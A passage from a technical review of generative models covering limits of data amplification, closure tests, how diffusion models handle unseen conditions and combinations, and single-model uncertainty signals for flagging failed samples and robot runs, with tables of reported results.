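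Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, show that amplification can increase the number of samples but not the information in them, and that it does not improve the resolution of the variables. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* interprets their result as an upper limit on n_equiv of about n_train^1.5, which for 1,000 training samples is about 32,000, or a G of 32. The Gaussian fit exceeds this limit because the limit assumes no prior knowledge of the distribution's shape.

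According to the same review, amplification can be trusted only if the distribution is as smooth as the network assumes and has no important features too fine for the training data to show. Simulations of known physics can meet these conditions, but measurements may not, because a narrow peak from an unknown particle could be missing from the model's output however many samples it generated. Amplification also doesn't help an analyst who already knows the right formula and can fit it to the original data.

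### Closure tests

A closure test checks whether a method recovers a known answer, in this case by comparing generated samples with real ones that the model did not train on. The outcome depends on how many real samples the tester uses. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, calculate that the best possible test can begin to detect the error of a fitted model at about

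N_test ≈ N_train / P

where P is the number of fitted parameters. The formula assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that P is small compared with N_train. For a Gaussian with a fitted mean and width, P is 2, so 1,000 training samples give a threshold of about 500 test samples. The test that Badaracco and colleagues actually used rejected such models once the test set grew larger than the training set.

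A model that passes with 500 test samples may therefore still be too inaccurate for an analysis that uses 100,000. Badaracco and colleagues conclude that the held-out set must be at least as large as the data set in the planned analysis. They also built a test that allows for the uncertainty of the fit, so it rejects a model only for errors that a limited training set cannot explain. With this test, the same model passed on test sets up to ten times larger. Their method works only with models whose uncertainty they can calculate, which restricts it to data with few dimensions.

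Testers should also compare the generated samples with the training set. According to *Sample Amplification* (2019), producing a larger data set that looks genuine is easier than learning the distribution, as long as the judge has not seen the training data.

The tails of a distribution take the most data to check. Measuring the rate of a one-in-10,000 event to within 10% takes about 100 such events, which means about a million real samples. Bahl and colleagues had 8 million unused simulations of the basic top-quark collisions, but only 200,000 of collisions with four additional jets (sprays of particles). About 40 of those 200,000 fell in the high-mass range. They estimated G in that range at about 10 for the two best networks, but 40 events were too few to confirm it.

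## Generating for unseen conditions and combinations

A user can also go beyond the training data in the request itself. Suppose a developer trains a model to draw shapes of a given colour and size, using red circles, red triangles and blue circles between 5 and 20 pixels in radius. Three kinds of request are new to this model:

- an unseen value, such as a red circle with a radius of 25 pixels
- an unseen combination of familiar values, such as a blue triangle with a radius of 10 pixels
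- a meaningless condition, such as a red circle with a radius of −3 pixels

The first two requests have correct answers, which the model could learn from more data. The third has no correct answer, so it involves neither ambiguity between valid outputs nor ignorance that more data would fix. The network still returns an image for −3, just as it does for 10, so the developer has to reject such requests by other means.

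### Values outside the training range

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes, so they knew exactly which values each model had seen. The models were 100% accurate on training values, and the table gives their accuracy on other values.

| Property | Training values | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range |
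|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre in each direction | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | (none exist) | 52.5% |

The models extrapolated slightly, drawing circles of radius 24 correctly in most cases but failing at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference, because the extra images came from the same range.

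How the number was encoded for the network mattered more. Accuracy on out-of-range radii was 51.5% with a plain linear layer, but 7.1% and 9.9% with two more elaborate encodings. A model that always drew the nearest training radius would also score 7.1%, because it would be correct on only one of the 14 radii tested. That radius is 21, where a circle of radius 20 overlaps the target enough to count as correct.

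For rotation, the network received the sine and cosine of the angle, so 405° was the same input as 45°. Angles near 0° were new, and ten models that differed only in their random seed gave very different results there. Over all the unseen angles, four models had an average error below 2°, three had an average error of 8° to 15°, and three had one above 30°. Every angle has one correct picture, so this variation comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data did not determine the output at the unseen angles, so it depended on the random seed.

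### Combinations of familiar values

For generating unseen combinations, variety in the training set matters more than its size. Sethi and colleagues trained models on about 15,000 images of coloured shapes each time, varying how many colours each shape appeared in. The models drew about 40% of unseen shape-colour pairings correctly with two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Adding more images of pairings already in the training set did not consistently improve the results.

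Shape and number were harder to combine. When the models had to control both, they got only 10% of shapes and 46% of numbers right on unseen pairings, even with three quarters of all pairings in the training set. In most of these images, the objects touched and merged.

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on coverage in rendered scenes with several objects. Each task had 100 pairings, such as ten colours with ten counts, and the researchers left between 10 and 80 of them out of training. Accuracy on the missing pairings fell as more were left out, least for the colours of two objects, more for counts, and most for the direction from one object to another.

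With half the pairings missing, the models confused purple with red or blue and drew one object too many or too few. But their errors in direction followed no clear pattern, which suggests the models had not learned direction as a separate property.

Unlike Sethi and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues found that larger training sets helped with unseen pairings. One likely reason is that their tasks were harder. With smaller training sets, their models often miscounted even for pairings they had seen.

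### Building a target from source distributions

Sometimes a theory predicts what an unseen combination should look like. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, study this case. Suppose a biologist has images of untreated cells, of cells given drug A and of cells given drug B, but none of cells given both. If the drugs act on separate mechanisms, the missing distribution is

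P_AB(x) = P_A(x)·P_B(x) / (Z·P₀(x))

Here P₀ describes untreated cells, and Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To see where the formula comes from, split the outcome into an upstream part x₁, which drug A changes, and a downstream part x₂, whose response to x₁ drug B changes:

- untreated: P₀(x₁)·P₀(x₂ | x₁)
- drug A: P_A(x₁)·P₀(x₂ | x₁)
- drug B: P₀(x₁)·P_B(x₂ | x₁)

Multiplying the last two and dividing by the first leaves P_A(x₁)·P_B(x₂ | x₁), in which each drug has its own effect.

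Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the products into sums:

score_AB = score_A + score_B − score₀

A diffusion model trained on the three known conditions provides all three scores, so a sampler can add them to generate cells treated with both drugs. Soiffer and colleagues distinguish two errors in the result.

The first error comes from the sampling procedure. Adding the models' scores gives the exact score of the combined distribution for clean data but usually not for noisy data, so a sampler that follows the sum can end in the wrong distribution even if every score is perfect. For example, combining Gaussians of variance 0.1 and 10 with a weight of one half each should give a variance of 0.20, but a deterministic sampler that adds the weighted scores gives 1. Feynman–Kac correction addresses this error by generating several samples, called particles, side by side. It gives each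 particle a weight that compensates for the mismatch, and at every step it copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones, so it has no effect with only one particle.

The second error is in the learned scores. A network learns them where its training data lie, but the target's samples may lie elsewhere.

### Why correcting the sampler can make things worse

Soiffer and colleagues used two-dimensional Gaussians, whose exact scores are known, to separate the two errors. Source A has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and source B has the reverse. If the base P₀ has variance 10 in both directions, the target has variance 1 in both and lies where training data are plentiful. If the base has variance 1 in both directions, the target has variance 10 in both and spreads into the corners. Both coordinates exceed 3 in absolute value in about 12% of the target's samples,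 but in only about 0.09% of source A's and 0.0007% of the base's.

In both set-ups, each source changes one coordinate and leaves the other as it is in the base. Soiffer and colleagues call this the factorised case, in which adding scores is exact at every noise level. They also tested base variances of 20 and 1.1, where adding scores is not exact. The table gives the distance between the generated samples and the target, where 0 is a perfect match. The learned scores come from 10,000 training samples.

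| Target | Learned scores, 1 particle | Learned scores, 256 particles | Exact scores, 1 particle | Exact scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the data, factorised | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Within the data, not factorised | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Outside the data, factorised | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Outside the data, not factorised | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

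In the last row, correction works very well with exact scores but makes the result much worse with learned ones. In the third row, the corrected sampler with learned scores is farther from the target than a sampler that ignored both drugs and returned the base distribution, which would be at a distance of 2.16.

A short calculation shows why. In the factorised case, write the base score as (u₁, u₂), source A's as (v₁, u₂) and source B's as (u₁, v₂). The combined score is (v₁, v₂). The particle weights depend on

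‖score_A‖² + ‖score_B‖² − ‖score₀‖² − ‖combined score‖²

With exact scores, every term cancels, so all particles keep equal weights. A network's estimate of u₂ differs slightly between source A and the base, and likewise for u₁, so the terms don't fully cancel. The remainder is entirely error, and the correction copies the particles for which this error happens to be large.

Sampling error is sometimes larger than score error. In the last row, the uncorrected sampler is already at 0.64 with exact scores, so most of its error comes from the sampling procedure. In a harder test with mixtures of Gaussians and learned scores, using 16 particles reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17, but using more increased it again (2.67 with 256). Score error matters more in the sense that it limits what a better sampler can achieve.

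More data reduces error slowly outside the training distribution. Going from 100 to 10,000 training samples cut the uncorrected error by a factor of 4.7 in the first row of the table but only 2.4 in the third. Sharing one network between the conditions also helped. The error in the third row was 0.39, compared with 0.76 when each source had its own network.

### The test with pictures of rooms

Soiffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with realistic pictures of rooms that were empty or contained a couch, a second object, or both. The second object was either a painting, which hangs on the wall clear of the couch, or a coffee table, which needs floor space as the couch does. When rooms with both objects were common in the training data, the uncorrected sampler mostly succeeded in generating a couch with a painting but often failed to generate a couch with a table. Correction with 16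 particles fixed the failures for both pairs.

When such rooms were rare, couches and paintings frequently appeared alone, couches and tables never appeared together, and many images were warped. Of these results, only the warped images are failures. In this version, 95% of each source's images show one kind of room, and each of the other three kinds makes up 1.7%. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95 for rooms with only a couch and 0.017 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017 for rooms with both objects. After normalisation, fewer than 1% of the target's rooms contain both objects, so a perfect sampler would also show them almost always apart. Soiffer and colleagues describe this target as consisting almost entirely of rooms with both, which does not follow from their numbers.

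### What is proved and what is conjectured

Soiffer and colleagues prove three results for exact scores. They derive the conditions under which a weighted combination of Gaussians is a valid distribution, show what the uncorrected deterministic sampler produces for certain Gaussians, and prove that the correction has no effect in the factorised case. Their main claim is a conjecture that, in some realistic settings, no method that acts only during sampling can efficiently produce the target. The evidence comes from experiments with one correction method and with models that have no design features meant to help with combinations.

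The first of these results also gives an exact example of a request for a distribution that does not exist. If the base variance in the last row of the table were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the density given by the formula would grow without limit away from the centre, but a sampler would still add the three scores and return points.

*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), however, reports recovering unseen combinations from the learned scores of a pretrained model. The method finds peaks in the learned density of noisy data, fits a Gaussian around each, and uses the product of these Gaussians to guide sampling. It requires every factor to be familiar on its own. This result does not refute the conjecture, which covers only some settings, but it suggests that learned scores can contain more usable information about new combinations than summing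 them extracts.

### Scenes with more objects than in training

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested whether a single model can draw more objects than appeared together in any training image, an ability called length generalisation. The training set had 1.5 million computer-rendered scenes, each with one to three simple objects, so it was limited in variety rather than size. Bradley then requested objects at up to 12 locations.

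The models differed in how they received the locations, and some had a modified "local" network. The table shows the largest number of objects that each model could draw.

| Locations given as | Ordinary network | Local network |
|---|---|---|
| A grid that marks every object | 7 | Not tested |
| A grid that marks one object, chosen at random | 2 | 9 |
| A list of all objects in random order | 3 | 9 |

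A model passed if it succeeded some of the time, so the counts overstate how reliably the models worked. At nine locations, the local network with a grid drew nine objects in 34% of images and ten in 31%.

The local network divides the image into 16 × 16 cells and denoises each one using only the surrounding block of 5 × 5 cells and the requested locations inside that block. It was trained on the same images and conditions as the ordinary network that failed. When Bradley enlarged the blocks to cover the whole image, the failure returned, so the restriction to local blocks had prevented it. Even after training on scenes with a single object, the local network could draw up to five objects, while the ordinary one always drew one.

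The ordinary network that reached seven objects had learned something similar without being constrained to. At high noise, its score near a requested location depended mainly on that location. In the two ordinary networks that failed, the score either did not depend on the requested locations or also depended on distant ones.

### Why locality helps

Suppose each strip has nine cells, each cell is empty or contains an object, and no strip in the training set has more than three objects. There are 512 possible requests, and the training set can cover at most 130 of them. If a network reads the whole request, the training data don't determine what it should draw for the other 382. The rule "draw an object wherever requested" fits the data, but so does "draw an object wherever requested, up to three". A network that fills each cell using only the request for that cell has two cases to learn,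 and both appear many times in the training set. A request for nine objects therefore presents it with no new case.

Bradley proves a general version of this. If each condition controls its own region of the image and the regions are independent, then the exact score at any pixel depends only on the pixels in its region and on that region's condition. The converse also holds. Real scenes only roughly satisfy this assumption, because objects hide one another and cast shadows. The approximation improves with more noise, so it is best early in generation, when the model determines the layout.

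The same reasoning applies to the Gaussians with empty corners. An ordinary network receives both coordinates, and its training data contains almost no points where both are large. A local network for the horizontal coordinate would receive only that coordinate, and 34% of its values in source A are larger than 3 in absolute value. For a point in the corner, each local network would then receive a value that is common in its training data. Soiffer and colleagues did not test such a network, but they expect progress to come from changes to architecture or training.

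Locality is still an assumption about the world. If strips never contain more than three objects because a fourth would not fit, the local network will produce invalid strips. A training set without any larger scenes cannot show whether the limit is a real constraint or a coincidence. Locality is also one explanation for generated hands with six fingers.

Many conditions, such as the word "watercolour" in a prompt, affect every pixel rather than one region. Bradley examined SDXL, a public text-to-image model, and found that each word influenced different parts of the image about equally. The model rarely put a horse, a dog and a cat in the requested places. Inside the network, concepts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, were partly separate. Their average similarity was about 0.3, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts from the same category and zero for complete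 separation. Bradley calls these findings only suggestive.

### Continuous and discrete training objectives

The training objective also affects how well a model combines familiar factors. Some image generators turn a picture into a grid of codes from a fixed list and learn to predict the codes, much as a language model predicts words. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared these discrete models with continuous ones, including diffusion models.

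Their simplest data set has two shapes, two colours and two sizes. The models trained on four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. The researchers then changed a diffusion model step by step into MaskGIT, a discrete model that fills in hidden codes. Encoding the images differently and training on partly hidden images made little difference to the final result. Replacing the diffusion objective with another continuous one lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell most when the model had to predict codes instead of continuous values.

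A second comparison used two models that generate an image piece by piece in a fixed order:

| Combinations | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| One factor away from a training combination | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Two factors away | 6.2% | 46.9% |

The two models fit the training combinations about equally well, so the discrete model did not simply learn less. Changing MaskGIT's size, learning rate or training time did not close its gap, but adding a second, continuous objective to its training closed part of it. In a test with driving videos, a continuous model produced two unseen pairings of turn direction and time of day 2.6 and 3.1 times as often as a discrete one, although both models were often wrong.

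Why this happens is unclear. Farid and colleagues speculate that continuous errors help a network keep the factors separate internally. One kind of model also receives codes as input while the other receives continuous values, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the objective.

### Incomplete conditions

Farid and colleagues also varied how much information the model received during training. The complete version included the exact colour and size of every shape. When they hid each factor in a random 10% of cases, the model usually failed to generate unseen combinations, even though they specified every factor when generating images. Rounding the values to two categories, such as "red" and "blue", made the results less stable, and combining the two changes produced the worst results.

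Every triangle in the training set was large and red, so when a triangle's colour was hidden, the network could fill it in correctly from the shape alone. This may have taught the network to link triangles with red, which would explain why it tended to draw a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one.

Captions for real photographs leave out some attributes and describe others imprecisely. The caption "a small circle", for example, omits the colour and doesn't give the exact size. Models that received text instead of exact values showed the same weakness.

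### How the failures look

Discrete models sometimes fail visibly. Asked for a blond man who is not smiling, a combination missing from its training set, MaskGIT produced a badly distorted face. Many other failures look like good images:

- Dropped objects. When Jeong and colleagues requested two everyday objects that had never appeared together in training, the model often drew only one.
- Return to the familiar. Bradley's ordinary network with a list of locations hardly ever drew more than three objects, the most it had seen. Sethi and colleagues' model, trained on two to seven circles, drew one to three when asked for none.
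- An answer to a different request. The red triangle is a perfectly good picture for someone who wanted a red triangle.

An unfamiliar value for one property can also make a model get familiar properties wrong. Sethi and colleagues trained a model to control size, position, shape and colour together. When the requested position was outside the training range, the model got the shape right in only 32% of images and the size right in 80%, although both were familiar. Colour accuracy stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size did not cause similar errors in the other properties.

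The red triangle would pass a check on image quality, and also a check on similarity to the training data, which it resembles very closely. The error appears only when someone compares the image with the request. Agreement between repeated samples does not help much either, because a network that responds smoothly to its conditions can give the same neighbouring answer every time.

### What training and test must share

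A model can generate correctly for a new combination of conditions when it has already learned the parts. Each value must have appeared in training with enough different values of the other conditions for the network to separate their effects. The conditions must also specify every factor that varies. The network must process the parts separately, either because its design forces it to or because it happened to learn to do so.

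A value outside the training range has no such familiar parts, so the model needs a rule that continues beyond the data. Networks do not reliably find one, even with a helpful encoding, as the ten arrow models show. Related examples can supply the rule. Weather models trained without strong cyclones in one region learned it from strong cyclones elsewhere.

The effect of each part must also stay the same when the parts are combined, and no amount of data on the separate parts can establish that. If drug A blocks drug B, the true distribution for cells given both drugs differs from P_A·P_B/P₀, so even exact scores and a perfect sampler would produce the wrong cells. Data on each drug alone would look the same whether or not the drugs interact, so an uncertainty signal computed from a model of those data cannot reveal the interaction. To detect it, the biologist has to treat some cells with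 both drugs.

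## Uncertainty signals read from one model's sampling path

Several proposed signals need only one trained model and quantities that it computes, or could easily compute, while generating a sample. Most are related to the posterior covariance, the spread of the clean data points that could have produced the current noisy point. This covariance can be calculated from how the velocity varies with position. A developer can therefore measure ambiguity from a single sample, but the same measurement does not necessarily detect ignorance.

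### The covariance identity

Let J be the Jacobian of the velocity field, a matrix containing the rate at which each component of the velocity changes with each component of the noisy point. For an ideal field,

Cov(x₁ | x_s = x) = ((1 − s)²/s)·(I + (1 − s)·J)

where I is the identity matrix. For a finite set of examples y₁, …, y_N with posterior mean m, the derivation takes three steps:

1. When x moves, the logarithm of the weight w_i changes at the rate s·y_i/(1 − s)², plus a term that is the same for every example. The weights still have to add up to 1, so w_i changes at the rate w_i·s·(y_i − m)/(1 − s)².
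2. Multiplying by y_i and adding over all examples gives the slope of the posterior mean, which is s/(1 − s)² times the covariance.
3. The velocity formula rearranges to m = x + (1 − s)·v, so the same slope is I + (1 − s)·J. Setting the two expressions equal gives the identity.

If many different examples could have produced x, a small shift in x changes their weights and moves the average, but it changes neither if only one example is plausible. Lv and colleagues derive the identity for any data distribution and credit the equivalent result for diffusion models to Manor and Michaeli (2024).

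For data at −1 and +1, the posterior variance is 1 − m². At s = 0.5, the factor (1 − s)²/s is 0.5. The velocity's slope at x = 0 is 2, so the identity gives a variance of 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1. At x = 0.5 the slope is −0.32 and the variance is 0.42. At x = 2 the slope is almost −2 and the variance is 0.001. All three values match 1 − m². The slope is therefore close to −1/(1 − s) at a settled point, and ambiguity raises it above that value.

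The signals differ in what they measure and what they cost.

| Signal | Extra training | Extra work per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the velocity | None | 64 passes of automatic differentiation |
| Bending of the path | None | Practically none |
| Variance of successive predictions | None | Practically none |
| Local intrinsic dimension | None | 32 network runs |
| Learned velocity variance | Fine-tuning | 24% to 36% more computation |
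| Learned noise in the weights | Full training with small extra networks | 0.3% for digits, 8% for crystals |

### Measuring the covariance directly

The Jacobian J for an image of 128 × 128 pixels has 268 million entries. A map of uncertainty per pixel requires only its diagonal, and a single score requires only the sum of the diagonal, the divergence. Lv and colleagues estimate both with a standard method. They draw a vector ε of random +1s and −1s, compute J·ε by automatic differentiation, multiply the result by ε component by component, and average over many draws. The product of two different components of ε averages to zero, while each component squared is 1, so only the diagonal of J remains. Using more than 64 vectors hardly changed the maps, and 64 took about 9 seconds per image.

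To test the score, they mixed real CIFAR-10 images with noise, let the model predict the clean image, and compared the score with the actual error. The rank correlation between score and error across images was 0.68 at s = 0.3 and 0.97 at s = 0.9. Disagreement among five separately trained models had a correlation with the error of at most 0.42. For individual pixels, the score's correlation with the error peaked at about 0.41.

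This test measures ambiguity almost by definition, because for an ideal network the expected squared error of the predicted image is the sum of the posterior variances. A high correlation shows that the network and the estimator work well on noisy versions of real images. The test contains no faulty generated images, so it does not show whether the score would detect them.

Lv and colleagues compared the most uncertain pixels inside tumours on brain scans with the tumours' outlines. The uncertainty maps matched the outlines about as well as maps from dropout, which runs the network 500 times with random parts switched off.

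Their main proposal is for one-step generators such as MeanFlow, which learns the average velocity over the whole run and uses it to map noise to an image in one step. Because there are no intermediate steps, they evaluate the identity once, at s = 0.01. With an ideal model, however, the result would be nearly the same for every sample. In the two-point example, the variance at s = 0.01 is above 0.999 for every x between −3 and +3, because the noisy point contains almost no information about the data.

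Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance approaches that of the whole data set as s goes to 0. Differences between samples at s = 0.01 therefore probably come mostly from network errors, which the identity magnifies. The factor (1 − s)²/s is 98 there, so in the two-point example a 1% error in J can double the variance or nearly cancel it. A trained network can also produce negative variances, which Lv and colleagues replace with zero. They tested accuracy for s from 0.3 to 0.9, so their tests do not cover s = 0.01.

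### How far the path bends

If only one output is possible, the posterior mean is a fixed point, and a run moves towards it in a straight line at constant speed. Otherwise the posterior mean moves during the run. Writing a dash for the rate of change along the run,

v′ = (m′ − v)/(1 − s) + (m − x)/(1 − s)² = m′/(1 − s)

because the last term on the left equals v/(1 − s) and cancels the −v. The velocity therefore changes only if the posterior mean does. Rao and colleagues turn this into a signal called denoising acceleration. Over p steps it is

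p × (sum of ‖v_t − v_{t−1}‖) / (sum of ‖v_t‖)

or the total change in velocity divided by the average speed. The sampler computes all these velocities anyway.

The posterior mean moves partly because x moves, which involves the covariance, and partly because s increases, so the link to the covariance is not an identity. Rao and colleagues prove only that the expected acceleration grows in proportion to the variance of the outputs when that variance is small, its shape is fixed and the field is exact.

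They therefore tested the signal on robot models. For each camera image, they drew several movements from different noise and measured how far apart these were. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between this spread and the acceleration ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. The correlation was usually higher when the acceleration was measured over only the first part of the path. For π0.5 on one set of tabletop tasks, it was 0.79 over the first five of ten steps and 0.54 over all ten. This is probably because dividing by 1 − s magnifies numerical errors near the end of the path.

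In a task with obstacles, the acceleration was high where the robot had to choose between routes. This reflects ambiguity, and more than one route may have been fine. To detect failures, Rao and colleagues added up how far the signal exceeded the level usual in successful runs and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. They set each threshold to give false alarms in about 10% of successful runs.

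| Method | Average share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | 66% |
| Best method based on 32 repeated samples | 60% |
| Best trained detector (16 successful and 16 failed runs) | 68% |

The averages cover four robot models on two benchmarks. For acceleration, the share ranged from 40% to 87%, and alarms typically came 18 to 34 movements before the end of the failed run. The trained detector might improve with more than 32 training runs.

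False alarms remain a problem when failures are rare. In one setting, π0.5 failed in 58 runs and succeeded in 1,878. The measured rates imply 49 correct alarms and about 180 false ones. Rao and colleagues argue that many false alarms mark real trouble that the robot recovered from, such as dropping an object and picking it up again.

The failures that acceleration missed show more about what it measures. In one run, the robot was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and acceleration stayed low throughout. Rao and colleagues attribute the mistake to the part of the model that interprets the instruction, so the part that generates movements had only one movement to produce. Acceleration also missed failures in precise tasks, such as pressing a small microwave button, where a tiny error causes failure.

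### Whether the prediction settles

Other signals measure whether a sample has stabilized. A diffusion model predicts the clean sample at every step, and Aithal and colleagues use the variance of these predictions over a chosen window of steps as their signal. In their experiments with clusters, the predictions for valid samples barely changed over the last 20 steps, while those for blends kept changing.

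The identity explains part of this behaviour. A sampler that adds fresh noise keeps shifting the noisy point, and each shift moves the prediction by the shift times the slope of the posterior mean. That slope is small at a narrow mode and large between modes. Without fresh noise, the prediction for a blend can stay constant. In Chen's smoothed score, for example, the point that ends at 0.5 has a predicted clean value of 0.5 at every later step, so its predictions have zero variance.

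| Data | Invalid samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| 25 clusters in a plane | 96% | 95% |
| Images of shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

About 5% of the shape images were invalid, so the filter discards roughly one good image for each bad one and lowers the invalid share to about 0.3%. The result for hands comes from about 130 images, 40 of them malformed. Aithal and colleagues also filtered samples before training each new model on the previous model's output. Invalid samples then built up more slowly on the clusters and shapes than when samples were discarded at random.

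The window has to suit the data. For the clusters it covered the last 15 or 20 steps, but for shapes it ran from step 150 to step 300 of 1,000, because the image had mostly settled by then. A developer without labelled failures would struggle to choose the window.

Sobieski and colleagues examine the finished sample instead. They add a little noise to it, have the network predict that noise, and use the squared error as an estimate of local intrinsic dimension. A good network can predict the part of the noise that pushes the sample off the surface on which the data lie, but not the part along the surface, because a sample shifted that way is just as plausible. Each direction along the surface therefore adds about 1 to the squared error.

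This signal is also closely related to the posterior covariance. In the σ notation, the ideal network's expected error equals the sum of the posterior variances divided by σ². With Chen's smoothed score and δ = σ, the estimate at low noise is about 1 halfway between the training points −1 and +1, and below 0.1 at either point.

Sobieski and colleagues tested how well three signals separate malformed from correct hands, using 128 generated hands that people had labelled. The variance of successive predictions worked least well. The spread of the finished images after 32 small changes to the starting noise worked slightly better, but it requires 32 complete new runs. Local intrinsic dimension worked clearly better than both. Its performance depended strongly on the noise level, and the researchers reported it at the best level, so it may do less well on new data.

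A valid image can vary in many ways, so a high dimension is not in itself an error. Sobieski and colleagues also cite Ross and colleagues, who found that an unusually low dimension marks memorised samples. Filtering out high-dimensional samples could therefore favour simple images and copies of training data.

### Variances that a network learns

Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, give the network a second output, a variance for each component of the velocity. Their method, UA-Flow, starts each run with zero variance and updates it at every step of size h:

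new variance = old variance + h² × predicted velocity variance + 2h × (diagonal of J) × old variance

The middle term adds new uncertainty, and the last term captures how the field stretches or shrinks the uncertainty already accumulated. Earlier errors grow where J is positive, such as near the point where paths split between modes, and shrink after the sample has settled into one mode, where J is negative.

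To test the scores as a filter, they generated 100,000 images per data set and discarded up to half of them, starting with the most uncertain. The remaining images resembled real ones more closely but covered less of the real variety. FID improved on ImageNet and worsened on CIFAR-10.

Small patches with high uncertainty also tended to lie further from real patches, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.61. Uncertainty correlated almost as strongly with rarity (0.40 to 0.61), even though the researchers had excluded patches outside the range of the data. The signal therefore also flags content that is unusual but possibly valid, which may explain the loss of variety.

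A test on Push-T, the block-turning task, shows the same trade-off. Stopping every run above a strict threshold left 122 of 1,000 runs, of which 91% succeeded, compared with 63% of all runs. But it also stopped about 516 of the 627 runs that would have succeeded. A looser threshold stopped 292 runs, and about half of these would have succeeded. Han and colleagues describe the robot results as preliminary.

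de Kruiff and colleagues treat the network's weights as uncertain instead. During training, small extra networks choose how much random noise to apply to the weights, depending on the input. A penalty discourages very low noise, so the noise should stay high where precise weights would improve the fit least. During generation, the method calculates the resulting variance of the velocity layer by layer, without repeated runs, and records it at every step.

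They tested several ways of turning this record into one score. The table gives the AUPRC for finding misplaced points on a checkerboard pattern, generated digits that a classifier labeled as the wrong number, and stable or nearly stable crystals.

| Score | Checkerboard | Digits (MNIST) | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Variation at the last step | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
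| Variation summed over the run | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Late variation divided by early variation | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Best supervised classifier of the whole record | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

None of the label-free scores did better on the digits than discarding digits at random, and two did worse. One possible reason is that a digit of the wrong class can still be a clean, typical digit. The supervised classifier reached 0.09, so the record contains some information about failures, but a developer needs labelled failures to extract it. Disagreement among five separately trained models did slightly better, at 0.11.

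The learned variance tracks the size of the divergence much more closely than it tracks failures. Summed over each run, variance and divergence had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 on crystals, 0.71 on the checkerboard and 0.57 on digits. On crystals, where the correlation was highest, the scores that needed no labels were hardly better than chance at detecting failures. de Kruiff and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a formal link between divergence during a run and confidence in the finished sample.

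The correlation is also hard to interpret because it leaves out the sign of the divergence. In the two-point example at s = 0.8, the divergence has a larger magnitude at x = 0.5, where the outcome is settled (about −5), than at x = 0.1, where some ambiguity remains (about +2).

The record is more useful for finding when the outcome is being decided and is still ambiguous enough to edit. de Kruiff and colleagues edited crystals by adding noise when the variance peaked and then continuing the run. Depending on the kind of edit, this succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points more often than adding the same noise at a random time.

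### Ambiguity in a perfect model

Posterior covariance remains even with unlimited data, so signals based on it can be high in an exact model. In the two-point example, a run from x = 0.1 starts with a velocity of −0.1 and ends at 2.4, which gives a denoising acceleration of about 2.6. When the data has only one possible value, the acceleration is 0. Both models are exact, so the difference comes entirely from ambiguity.

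Rao and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of possible outputs. They justify using it to detect failures with the observation that failing robots often produce scattered movements. This is a reasonable argument for a particular robot and task, but the threshold would have to change if the task offered more valid choices, which would also increase the spread.

Another answer is to measure variance late in generation, when an exact model would already have settled on a mode. In the two-point example, about 98% of noisy points have a variance above 0.01 at s = 0.5, but fewer than 0.1% do at s = 0.8, so high variance at that stage would suggest an error. This reasoning supports the signal that Aithal and colleagues measured at the end of generation for their clusters. It also supports the ratio of late to early variation, which was the best label-free score on the checkerboard. It applies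 less well to Aithal and colleagues' images of shapes, where the window came early in the run. Some covariance also remains late in generation whenever valid images can vary continuously.

Han and colleagues answer the objection by changing what the network learns. If they trained the variance output on the ordinary targets x₁ − x₀, it would learn the spread of the targets as well as the network's own error. They therefore add a correction to the squared error:

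(v − target)² + û² − target²

Here û is an estimate of the ideal velocity u. If û is exact, the average of this expression over all targets at a point is (v − u)², which is the network's error alone, so a perfect network would have zero variance.

Estimating û is difficult. Han and colleagues do it by averaging the velocities towards the examples in a training batch, weighted by how well each example explains the noisy point. For images, one example soon dominates the average, which then equals the target itself. On ImageNet, the average size of the correction was 0.58 in the first tenth of generation, 0.015 in the second and practically zero after that.

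For most of the run, the variance output therefore learns the squared distance between the network's prediction and the one training image that the noisy point came from. Part of this distance is legitimate ambiguity, because a network that generates new images should not predict that image exactly when others with different details could also be valid. In principle the correction removes this ambiguity, but with a finite set of images it does so mainly near the start of the run.

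### Unfamiliar inputs

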